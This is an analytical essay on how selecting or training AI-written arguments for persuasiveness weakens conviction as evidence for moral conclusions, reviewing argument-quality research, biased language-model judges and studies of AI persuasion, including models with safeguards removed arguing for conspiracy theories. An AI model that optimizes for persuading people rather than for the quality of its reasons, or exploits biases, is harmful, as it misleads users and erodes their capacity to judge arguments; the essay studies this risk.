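# How optimization separates the persuasiveness of arguments from their quality, and what this means for moral views

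## The argument and the terms it uses

People usually treat being convinced by an argument as a sign that its conclusion is right, and most of the time this serves them well. But Plato already complained that a skilled speaker can win over a crowd without giving it good reasons. Research on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, has made this complaint more exact. A computer can now write many versions of an argument, estimate how persuasive a particular audience would find each one, and keep the one with the highest estimate. Developers can also train a model until it produces such arguments by default. Writers on the subject ask how far being convinced by such an argument is still evidence that its conclusion is right. They ask this mostly about moral conclusions, because nobody can check those by experiment.

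Suppose a charity wants to convince one donor that well-off people have a duty to give a tenth of their income to strangers abroad. It asks a language model for a thousand drafts of a letter to her. A second model, given the donor's old letters and survey answers, simulates her as a reader and scores each draft from 0 to 100 on how much she would agree after reading it. The charity sends only the highest-scoring draft. The donor reads it, finds no objection to it, and changes her mind.

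That draft may have won because it gives the clearest reasons for the duty, or because it opens on a hospital ward at night, borrows her turns of phrase and leaves out the one objection she would have raised. Probably both helped. The donor never sees the rejected drafts, so she cannot tell how much each contributed. She has only the letter and her own conviction, and the charity chose the letter for its ability to produce that conviction.

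The *judge* is the person, group or model that someone wants an argument to persuade. In the charity example, the charity cares about persuading the donor, but the judge that did the choosing was a simulated donor. *Persuasiveness* is how far an argument moves a given judge toward its conclusion, measured as a change in stated belief, choice or behaviour. It depends on the judge, so the letter that moved the nurse might irritate her brother. *Argument quality* is how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion, regardless of who accepts it. A sound argument, one with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, can fail to persuade any reader. *Excess persuasiveness* is the part of an argument's persuasiveness that its quality does not explain, such as whatever the description of the ward at night added.

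Nobody can measure the quality of an argument directly. Someone who wants good arguments and ranks them by how many people agree with them is therefore using a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects or trains arguments for a measured result. Keeping the highest-scoring of ten drafts applies a little pressure, and keeping the highest-scoring of a thousand applies more. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself over many rounds so that its outputs score higher, can apply a great deal.

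Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once people optimize the proxy. For example, a school can raise its test scores by drilling pupils on past exam papers without improving their understanding. Theorists distinguish several formal varieties of the law.

### The numbered argument

With these terms the worry about the donor's letter becomes an argument with five premises.

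1. Ordinarily, better arguments persuade people more than worse ones do.
2. How far an argument persuades a given judge also depends on things other than its quality.
3. Strong selection for persuading that judge favours arguments that excel in those other things.
4. On moral questions, little independent evidence exposes the error when a persuasive argument is wrong.
5. AI makes such selection cheap and strong.

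Conclusion: being convinced by a moral argument becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

The conclusion needs premise 1, even though the premise can look out of place in a pessimistic argument. If good reasons did not influence people, being convinced would never have been evidence of anything, so there would be no evidence to weaken. A cynic who thinks that only tone and group loyalty change minds should reject premise 1, and should already distrust moral conviction regardless of AI.

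Few people will dispute premise 2 in its weak form. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding stated in its title. A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so a model that convinces someone of a false conspiracy theory must get some of its persuasive force from something other than soundness. It is harder to say how large that share is and whether it varies much from one argument to the next.

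The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the easiest to overstate. Suppose the simulated donor's score could be split into a part due to the reasons and a part due to everything else. Draft 212 earns 40 points for its reasons and 10 for the rest, while draft 640 earns 25 and 35. The charity sends draft 640 because it wins by 60 points to 50, so the donor receives the worse argument. With other numbers she would have received the better one. If reasons contribute to the score at all, the winner of a thousand drafts will normally have better reasons than a draft picked at random. Premise 3 therefore implies that a high score overstates how good a selected argument is, not that the argument is bad. The overstatement grows with optimization pressure, by an amount that depends on how widely the drafts differ in quality and in everything else that affects the score.

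A search against a simulated reader can also turn up drafts that exploit mistakes in the simulation. Those drafts may not persuade the real donor, and then her conviction is safe only because the letter fails. The argument therefore applies to the extent that the simulation is accurate or the selection uses real people's responses.

Premise 4 ties the argument to morality. An engineer who accepts a persuasive but mistaken calculation will eventually see the bridge sag, but a person who accepts a persuasive but mistaken view of what she owes to strangers may never encounter an event that reveals the mistake. Disagreement from other people, or a clash with convictions she holds more firmly, may still alert her to it. Formal proof is a stricter check, and Michael Dickens (2026), in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, argues that it is the one part of moral philosophy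 where AI systems might soon do measurable good. His examples include an impossibility theorem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published in 2000. Such proofs derive a conclusion that is hard to accept from axioms that each look reasonable, so the reader must either reject an axiom or accept the conclusion.

Proofs still need some human judgment. Dickens asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for new impossibility proofs in three separate sessions. He found one result somewhat interesting and the other two uninteresting, and he remarks that judging whether a proof is interesting would be the hard part of any larger test.

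Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* contains a reply to premise 4. It proposes comparing methods of inquiry on questions whose answers people can verify, and then using the best one on philosophical questions whose answers nobody can verify. This assumes that a method that finds the truth on the first kind of question is also likely to find it on the second. The assumption is reasonable, but a small piece of informal evidence counts against relying on it too heavily. A commenter under Dickens's post, who had tried language models on formal philosophy, found them surprisingly bad at it given how good they had become at mathematics. The commenter suggests that the models' training text contains little bad mathematics and a huge amount of bad philosophy. This is one person's experience with models that newer ones keep replacing, and it shows only that transfer from checkable fields can fail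 where one would most expect it to work.

The clearest sign that premise 5 is true is how well AI systems already persuade. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, summarises a study by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, on policy issues and on how much money people might give to charity. This bears on the strength of AI persuaders, but it does not by itself show why they are more persuasive. An AI system could beat an expert by having more relevant facts to hand, which would be quality and not excess. The cheapness half of the premise needs less support, since a thousand drafts of a letter now cost next to nothing and would take a human writer years.

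The conclusion concerns how much the donor can infer from finding the letter convincing, and leaves open whether its argument is good. Knowing about the thousand drafts doesn't change how well the letter's reasons support the duty to give, which would be the same if a friend had written it word for word. The selection would not harm a reader who could measure an argument's quality without relying on her own sense of conviction. But people judge arguments by working through them and noticing whether they agree, and the selection optimizes for that reaction.

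### Where the argument came from

The idea in this form goes back to 2018, when Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* compared human values to machine-learning systems that fail on adversarial inputs. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly can mislabel one after its pixels are changed in a way no person would notice, and someone who searches for such changes will find them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be less vulnerable. He imagined AI systems that work faithfully for their users and still do damage, for example by placing people in situations so new that their values give essentially random answers, or by inventing pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist. An AI system trying to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for inputs that make their values fail, and Dai counted philosophical and moral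 arguments among these inputs.

One commenter on the post thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. People's quick intuitions may well go wrong in unfamiliar settings, but people also reason explicitly, and should notice that way when something is off. Dai answered that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial inputs, arguments "that are extremely persuasive but wrong". He agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. He thought this check often protects people from one another, though it may have failed with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults, and that it was unlikely to hold under heavier optimization. The commenter conceded part of this but kept an objection that still has force, which is that human reasoning has coped well in environments very far from the one in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers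 fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on.

Another commenter asked what it could mean for a person's values to be vulnerable. A classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the facts about the picture, but a value system has no obvious outside standard to disagree with, unless there is an objective morality. Dai had no formal answer, but suggested informally that a person's values make sense only within a small region of possible situations and behave more or less at random outside it, so nobody should mistake the random part for what the person really values. The word "right" in the numbered argument raises the same difficulty. Those who believe in moral facts can read it as "true". Everyone else needs a substitute, such as what the donor would accept after long reflection under good conditions, and a letter chosen for its effect on her this afternoon can also persuade her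 of something she would not accept after such reflection.

Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, shifted the focus from the audience to the training process. His April 2026 post on proofs warned that training AI systems to be better at philosophy might make them better at persuading people of incorrect positions. Later in 2026, he made this danger the subject of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning. He argued that even if developers build a friendly superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, it could still offer mistaken guidance so persuasive that humanity permanently takes a wrong path.

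Dickens predicts what would happen if a developer used an obvious method to improve a model at philosophy, though he reports no experiment. The developer has the model write philosophical arguments, asks professional philosophers to rate them, and trains the model to strengthen whatever earned high ratings. The philosophers are the judge and their rating is the proxy, so the model learns to write what sounds right to philosophers. This prediction depends on premises 2 and 4 together. If professional philosophers rated arguments for quality alone, or if somebody could later catch their mistakes and correct the ratings, the training would do what the developer wanted. Some have proposed providing that correction by having AI systems detect philosophy optimized for persuasion, but whether this would work is disputed.

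### Manipulation and intent

Two stronger claims should be kept separate from this argument. The first is that all persuasion, or all persuasion by machines, is manipulation. This contradicts premise 1, under which ordinary persuasion has a real connection to good reasons. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* gives the counterexample of an AI system that changes someone's view by supplying accurate information about a policy question. It adds that rewarding models for leaving users' views as they were might lead them to stop people from changing their minds even when the people want to. The second claim is that people should ignore every moral argument from a machine. The donor may have been right to change her view, and someone who ignored all such arguments would reject good ones along with the ones selected for persuasiveness, and would lock in whatever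 errors she started with.

The numbered argument also does not require the persuader to intend to deceive. The charity in the example may sincerely believe in the duty to give, and every sentence in its letter may be true. Dai wrote that AI systems might produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments "at our own request or in a sincere attempt to help us". He treated deliberate attacks on people's values as a second problem, in which an attacker can easily test whether the target has accepted the new values but a defender has no clear way to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed paper, makes a related argument that does depend on falsehood. It argues that AI systems will come to persuade far better than humans, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that they will not be reliably truthful. The numbered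 argument would hold even if that problem were completely solved, because a perfectly truthful model can still choose which truths to mention and in what order. If its training rewarded agreement, it will have learned to make the choices that win the most agreement from the judge it faces.

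## What makes an argument good, and how that is measured

In the charity example, each draft of the letter had one number for its reasons and another for everything else, but real letters don't come with such numbers. If readers' responses were the only way to measure how good a draft's reasons are, excess persuasiveness would be zero by definition, and selection could not widen the gap between persuasiveness and quality. Philosophers have standards of quality that do not depend on the reader's response. But researchers mostly measure quality by asking people or models for a judgment, and persuasiveness usually influences those judgments somewhat.

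### Soundness and cogency

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Neither property depends on the audience. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, give the example of an argument that President Biden likes fish because he is a cat and all cats like fish. The argument is valid but unsound, because he is not a cat.

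Soundness is still a poor definition of a good argument. "All cats are mammals, therefore all cats are mammals" is sound, but it gives no reason to anyone who doubts the conclusion. An organic sticker on an orange is a good reason to expect less pesticide in it, but the inference is not valid, since someone may have put the sticker on the wrong orange. In most everyday arguments, as in this one, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

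Philosophers who study everyday reasoning therefore use a looser standard. An argument is *cogent* if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to make it rational to draw the conclusion. "Acceptable" means worthy of belief, and it replaces "true" because often nobody knows whether a premise is true. Ivanova and Gubelmann point out that this makes an argument's quality depend on its audience again. People who know no zoology may reject the premise that whales are mammals, and people who distrust the food industry may give the sticker no weight. Ivanova and Gubelmann recommend judging the logic of an argument by relevance and sufficiency alone.

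*The Social Epistemology of Argument* reduces the problem by distinguishing acceptance, which is what an audience believes, from acceptability, which is what it would be right for the audience to believe. What the donor knows about foreign aid affects which premises she has reason to believe, but her liking for the letter's phrasing does not. A letter can therefore be a good argument for her and a poor one for an aid economist, but her enjoyment of it doesn't make the argument better.

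### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi et al., 2017) sorts the standards in the literature into three groups. Logical quality is cogency. Rhetorical quality is success in persuading the target audience, and it depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a suitable style and a good order of presentation. Dialectical quality is how much an argument helps people who disagree settle the issue, which includes answering foreseeable objections. Including subdivisions and an overall quality score, the taxonomy has fifteen dimensions.

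One example from Wachsmuth and colleagues is the moral argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and executing a person violates that right. They comment on this argument without scoring it, but its rough score is easy to estimate on the scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high) that they use for other texts.

Its logic might earn a 2. The conclusion follows if one adds the unstated assumption that the state must never violate an inalienable right, but a death penalty supporter who thinks murderers forfeit their right to life has no reason to accept it. Its rhetorical score depends on the reader. Someone who leans against executions may find it short, clear and stirring, and give it a 3, while someone angry about a recent murder trial may give it a 1. Its dialectical score is probably 1, because it does not mention deterrence, forfeiture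 or what the state owes to victims.

In the numbered argument, quality means the logical group and the dialectical requirement to answer objections, while persuasiveness belongs to the rhetorical group. The philosopher Siegel (2023) also gives priority to epistemic norms, which concern reasons for belief, while accepting that people can legitimately evaluate arguments along several dimensions.

It is less clear whether people can keep the groups apart when they score real texts. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 short texts from debate websites, on issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. For the 304 texts that all three experts considered arguments, cogency and persuasive effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This could support premise 1, since we would expect it if good reasons made arguments effective. But the experts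 only estimated how persuasive each text would be, without testing it on readers. They may have formed one general impression of each text and based all their scores on it.

Ivanova and Gubelmann looked at the individual scores in this and two other datasets, and some of what they found supports this suspicion. In one dataset, two raters each scored the same texts for logic, rhetoric and dialectic. One gave logic and rhetoric the same score for 72% of the texts, and the other for 88%. In another, crowd workers compared pairs of arguments on one dimension at a time, so different people usually judged the logic and the rhetoric of a pair. The verdicts on logic and rhetoric matched for only 45% of the pairs. The data don't show whether this is because people separate the dimensions better when they consider one at a time, or simply because the verdicts came from different people.

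We can also learn little from the experts' scores about heavily selected arguments. Emotional appeal had a correlation of only 0.31 with effectiveness, but 235 of the 304 texts received the middle score for it, and Wachsmuth and colleagues note that many texts didn't use emotion. Emotional appeal would vary much more among a thousand letters written to move one donor.

The experts' agreement was moderate at best. Seven of the researchers first scored twenty comments and reached at most 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. After the group rewrote its guidelines, the two of the three experts who agreed most reached 0.51 for overall quality, 0.44 for cogency and 0.26 for emotional appeal. At least two of the three gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension, but three people picking at random among three scores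 would produce such a majority 78% of the time.

### Strong arguments by pretest and by vote

Psychologists who study persuasion have long needed strong and weak arguments for their experiments. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, whose work in the 1980s shaped the field, pretested draft messages on people who had reason to think carefully. They classed a message as strong if it drew mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it drew mostly unfavourable ones.

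In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe objects that sorting messages this way defines quality by its effect. If experimenters classify messages as strong because they appeal to careful readers, they learn little from finding that strong messages persuade careful readers. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

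O'Keefe notes that the strong messages contained more relevant evidence and cited sources with less apparent self-interest, and he thinks the most plausible hypothesis is that they persuaded because their arguments were better. But he argues that nobody can establish this without a standard of quality that is independent of persuasive effect. He also expects people to notice some flaws in arguments and miss others. Even careful readers, for example, seem to give a single case too much weight compared with statistics about many cases. The charity's description of one hospital ward at night would benefit from this error, and the added persuasiveness would count as strength in a pretest.

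Computer scientists have collected ratings on a much larger scale. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes 30,497 arguments on 71 controversial topics, which a team at IBM collected from crowd workers. The arguments are between 35 and 210 characters long, and the team promised extra pay for good ones. Ten raters then judged each argument by saying whether, leaving their own opinion aside, they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on that side of the topic. The team turned these yes-or-no answers into a score between 0 and 1, giving more weight to raters who tended to agree with others.

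The raters agreed very little about quality, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Carelessness does not explain this, because the same people reached 0.83 when they had to say which side an argument supported. When the team randomly split the ten answers for each argument into two halves and scored each half separately, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.42.

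The scores still contain some information. A near-empty comment saying that the writer agrees and payday loans should be banned scored 0.09. When two arguments differed by more than 0.75 points, a fresh group of raters always preferred the higher-scoring one, although fewer than 1% of pairs differed that much. When they differed by 0.25 or less, the fresh raters preferred the higher-scoring argument only 66% of the time. Crowd scores can therefore filter out very weak arguments, but they are unreliable for choosing between two competent ones, which is what a charity comparing its best few drafts has to do.

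The question about the speech also leans towards persuasion. Toledo and colleagues at IBM, who introduced it in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), asked raters to imagine using the argument to produce a persuasive speech. A rater can answer "yes" because the reasons are good or because the argument would appeal to a crowd. To see what the scores reflected, the team had experts rate 100 of the arguments on ten of the fifteen dimensions. The top and bottom fifths differed most in relevance to the issue, by 0.72 points on a three-point scale, and next in persuasive effectiveness, by 0.64. The comparison left out emotional appeal and credibility, so it cannot show how much they contributed. What the scores reflect matters because researchers have since used ratings of this kind as the reward when training a model to make moral arguments.

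Another approach is to examine how an argument persuades. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to undermine a person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same conversation. A rater would have to judge how much each contributed to the client's decision, which again raises the problem of excess persuasiveness.

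In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the parts by having raters score each side's qualities as well as pick a winner. They ran 100 Oxford-style debates, formal contests with a proposing and an opposing side, between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the speakers were, and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of its debates. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most matters of substance, including evidence and originality.

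The better-presented side was thus only slightly more likely than not to win, which suggests that polish alone did not count for much with these raters. But the same people gave all the scores, so a general impression may have influenced each score, as it may have with the experts who scored the debate-site texts. The raters' own views also tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. They may have moved because that side had the better case, or they may have named it the winner because it had moved them.

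### Language models as judges

Language models can score arguments much faster than a crowd can, and developers increasingly use them to judge text. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these judges can tell a well-made argument from one whose conclusion fits what they learned in training. Its dataset, ConvinceQA, has 27,756 arguments for and against claims that are matters of opinion, misinformation or harmful statements such as stereotypes.

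Zahraei and colleagues asked fifteen models to rate persuasiveness from 1 to 7. One model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. When the researchers added the word "not", the model gave it a 6 and praised it for relying on evidence, though it contains none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1. For harmful claims under one of the prompts, the average gap between the ratings of a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for the small model Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap the researchers report is 3.4 points.

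The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, and none removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation. Telling the model to keep its views out of the rating made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of the conditions. In 88% of the written explanations for undeserved high scores, the model noted the missing evidence and gave the high score anyway. In nearly all the rest, it appealed to an unnamed scientific consensus.

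The claim about bleach is false, so one could argue that the models were right to mark it down. To rule this out, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a model on 1,002 documents that praised him. Its score for the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most striking examples, and the average shifts were smaller, about 1 to 1.7 points. There are no facts about Anvik for the model to be right about, so the training must have caused the shifts.

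The size of the bias varies widely between models. Gemma-2-9b took 3.4 points off well-written essays with harmful conclusions, while Llama-3.1-8B took off only 0.24. The named models are mostly small, and all are older than the strongest systems of 2026, so these figures may not hold for the judges that developers use now. If they do, models are poor at detecting excess persuasiveness in moral arguments. A model whose training favoured generosity would score the charity's letter too highly as an argument, and the extra points would look like a sign of quality. It would also underrate a careful argument for a conclusion its training disfavoured.

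### What can be checked in a moral argument

A reader who distrusts overall ratings can still check separately whether a moral argument's conclusion follows, whether its factual premises are true, whether its principle gives acceptable results in similar cases, and whether it stands up to objections.

Checking validity catches arguments that change the meaning of a word halfway. Suppose the charity's letter claims that nobody may harm strangers, that keeping one's money harms them, and that the donor must therefore give. In the first claim "harm" most naturally means making people worse off, and in the second it means failing to make them better off. Once the donor uses one meaning throughout, one of the claims loses its appeal. The check doesn't catch an appealing but false premise in a valid argument, however. Suppose someone argues that an act wrongs a person only if it leaves that person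 worse off, that reading your sister's diary without her ever finding out leaves her no worse off, and that doing so therefore doesn't wrong her. This argument is valid, and its first premise sounds like common sense until one sees what it implies. Its validity shows only that any mistake must be in a premise.

Facts are easier to verify, at least in principle. If the letter states that a tenth of the donor's income would protect two hundred children from malaria every year, she can look for independent estimates. It is harder to check a letter that makes only true statements but persuades by leaving something out. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly argue that rational persuasion can lead to harm when someone reasons well from incomplete information, for example when a person gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. To catch an omission, the donor has to know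 which facts to look for, and a writer who has studied her old letters may know which ones she won't think of.

We can test the argument against the death penalty by applying its principle to other cases. If everyone has an inalienable right to life and killing a person violates it, then a police officer who kills a gunman to save his hostages violates it too. The author must either condemn the officer or explain the difference. If she says that the gunman's threat to others weakens his right, she no longer holds her premise without exception. But this test doesn't reveal that a principle is bad if its holder is willing to live by it. For example, a man who thinks nobody should help the weak passes the test if he refuses help when he is weak himself.

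Whether an argument survives objections is the most demanding check and the hardest to define. Wachsmuth and colleagues observe that the number of possible objections may be infinite, so they require an argument to answer only those its author could anticipate. Even so, only one of their 304 texts earned the top score on this criterion. A skilled persuader can exploit the relaxed requirement by raising and answering a few easy objections, which leaves the reader with the impression that no others exist. If the reader thinks of another and the persuader answers that too, the reader still has to judge whether the answer was good or only sounded good.

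If moral arguments had no quality beyond what convinces a person at a given moment, she could never be wrong to be convinced, and the charity would have improved its moral reasoning simply by choosing the draft that scored highest with her. Few people would accept this about their own past changes of mind. A more careful version of this view judges an argument by what the same judge would accept if she were better informed and less hurried, which is the substitute for moral truth that the numbered argument already allows. O'Keefe lists similar conditions, prior knowledge and freedom from distraction, among the things that enable a reader to examine a message closely. But if the judge's informed judgment depends on the order in which she learns things, there may be several answers to what she would accept, and a persuader who controls the order could choose among them.

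## Why better arguments usually persuade more

According to premise 1, better arguments ordinarily persuade more than worse ones. Evolution gives one reason to expect this. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. A speaker often gains from being believed whether or not she is right, so a listener who believed everything would soon suffer for it. People therefore check what others tell them, a habit that Sperber and his colleagues named *epistemic vigilance*. One check is to ask whether the speaker deserves trust, but a listener who relied on trust alone would reject true and useful information from strangers and rivals.

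Arguments get around this problem. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), imagines Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plan, because he has given her a reason she can assess for herself.

The theory predicts that people treat their own arguments differently from other people's. People making an argument want to convince, so they look for points on their own side, and they don't look very hard because it is easier to offer a quick reason and improve it if someone objects. People evaluating an argument risk being misled, so they should demand good reasons, but they should also accept good reasons when they get them, or they would gain nothing by listening. McRaney (2022) describes an experiment in which people wrote arguments for their own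 answers and later examined those arguments more carefully when researchers passed them off as someone else's.

*The rationality of informal argumentation*, by the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), uses probability theory to measure how strong an argument is. On their account, an argument's strength depends on its content as well as its form, and many textbook "fallacies" are sometimes good arguments. The central quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false.

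Arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength. One example is the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found that it does harm. Suppose a safe drug passes its trials 95% of the time. If the only trial was so small that a harmful drug would pass it 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, and someone who started at 50% should become 58% confident that the drug is safe. If the trials were so thorough that a harmful drug would pass them only 2% of the time, the ratio is 47.5, and she should become 98% confident.

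In two experiments, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) found that an argument's content and its source's reliability combine by multiplication, as the theory predicts, so a good reason has less force when it comes from an unreliable speaker. Mercier reports that people's reactions to everyday arguments generally vary as the Bayesian standard requires, and that they discount experts who have a conflict of interest. This supports premise 1 without defining a strong argument as one that convinces people. The standard is harder to apply to the charity's letter, because nobody knows how to estimate how probable its reasons would be if there were no duty to give.

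### Whether good practice costs persuasive success

O'Keefe objected to defining strong arguments by their effect. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), he instead started from practices that theorists of argument recommend for reasons other than persuasiveness. He then combined the results of experiments that compared versions of a message with and without the practice.

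Most of the practices helped a little. Stating the conclusion outright was more persuasive than leaving it unstated, with a correlation of 0.10 across 17 studies, and stating it in more detail had the same correlation across 18 studies. Persuasion had a correlation of 0.07 with naming the sources of information and 0.14 with spelling out the supporting reasons. Refuting the other side's arguments was more persuasive than ignoring them, with a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Mentioning those arguments without answering them was less persuasive than ignoring them, with a correlation of -0.05 across 65 studies.

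These effects are small. If the average message persuaded half its readers, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that about 55 in a hundred accepted the better version and 45 the worse one. O'Keefe doesn't claim that good practice always persuades more people or that dubious tactics never work, and he discussed contrary findings in *Potential Conflicts between Normatively-Responsible Advocacy and Successful Social Influence* (2007). Someone arguing for a false conclusion can also follow all of these practices. The correlations therefore show that careful messages persuade more people than careless ones, which is only part of premise 1.

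O'Keefe also reports that strong arguments gain more of an advantage over weak ones when readers think harder about them. But much of this evidence uses pretested messages, which O'Keefe objected to. Uleman, Kressel and Rim (2011), in a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's article, likewise call it completely circular to cite such research as proof that people can recognise good arguments.

### Problems with provable answers

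Puzzles avoid this circularity because the experimenter knows the right answer before anyone responds to an argument for it. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave 42 students this puzzle and two similar ones, then showed each student an argument from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer did so in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for the wrong one.

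A larger online test used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 switched after reading an argument for the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched to the wrong answer.

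Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the successful argument merely sounded good. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which the puzzle doesn't give enough information to answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. These arguments had persuaded many people when they supported the right answer, but now that they supported a wrong one, only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed her mind.

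The researchers then had students solve the puzzle about Linda alone and again in small groups. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which at least one member had started with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new versions on their own, so at least some had learned the reasoning instead of giving in.

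Confidence matters more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs chose the right answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs chose the wrong one. Part of the difference may come from people who reach the right answer by guessing and so can't explain it. Right answers do seem to spread through explanation. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a surprising right answer spread through large groups that could discuss it, but little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers.

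Mercier reports that discussion also improves economic and political forecasts, medical diagnoses and the detection of lies. People can't prove these answers on the spot but can usually check them later. The evidence is weaker for questions of value. In studies of citizens discussing policy, better arguments generally changed more opinions, but in some cases repetition seemed to matter more than quality. Children as young as three prefer a witness's report to a circular explanation, yet in one experiment children up to the age of eight had trouble telling strong from poor arguments for dividing resources unequally. Judging arguments about fairness may be a harder skill, but one experiment with children is weak evidence for that.

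### AI systems arguing for true and false conclusions

Conversations with language models can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes tests of this on theories about two recent events, the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Republicans believed these theories more strongly at the start, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the effect of the conversations differed by party. Such results might show that the truth is persuasive, or that a language model can persuade people of whatever it argues for. To tell which, researchers also have to test models that argue for conspiracy theories.

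Costello and colleagues tested whether truth helps an argument in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated it again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. If truth helps an argument, arguing against the theories should work better than arguing for them, and the gap between the two effects measures the advantage.

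| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

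In the first two experiments, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. The three newer models in the table were allowed to invent evidence, and their advantages averaged about zero but varied considerably. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to support them, and its listeners ended up 14 points less convinced. Arguments for the truth did better among people who changed their minds a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

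Participants in that experiment also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Costello and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model as more adversarial when it argued against a theory because they had chosen theories they already found partly credible. If that also raised their ratings of the arguments for the theories, they judged those arguments stronger partly because the model agreed with them.

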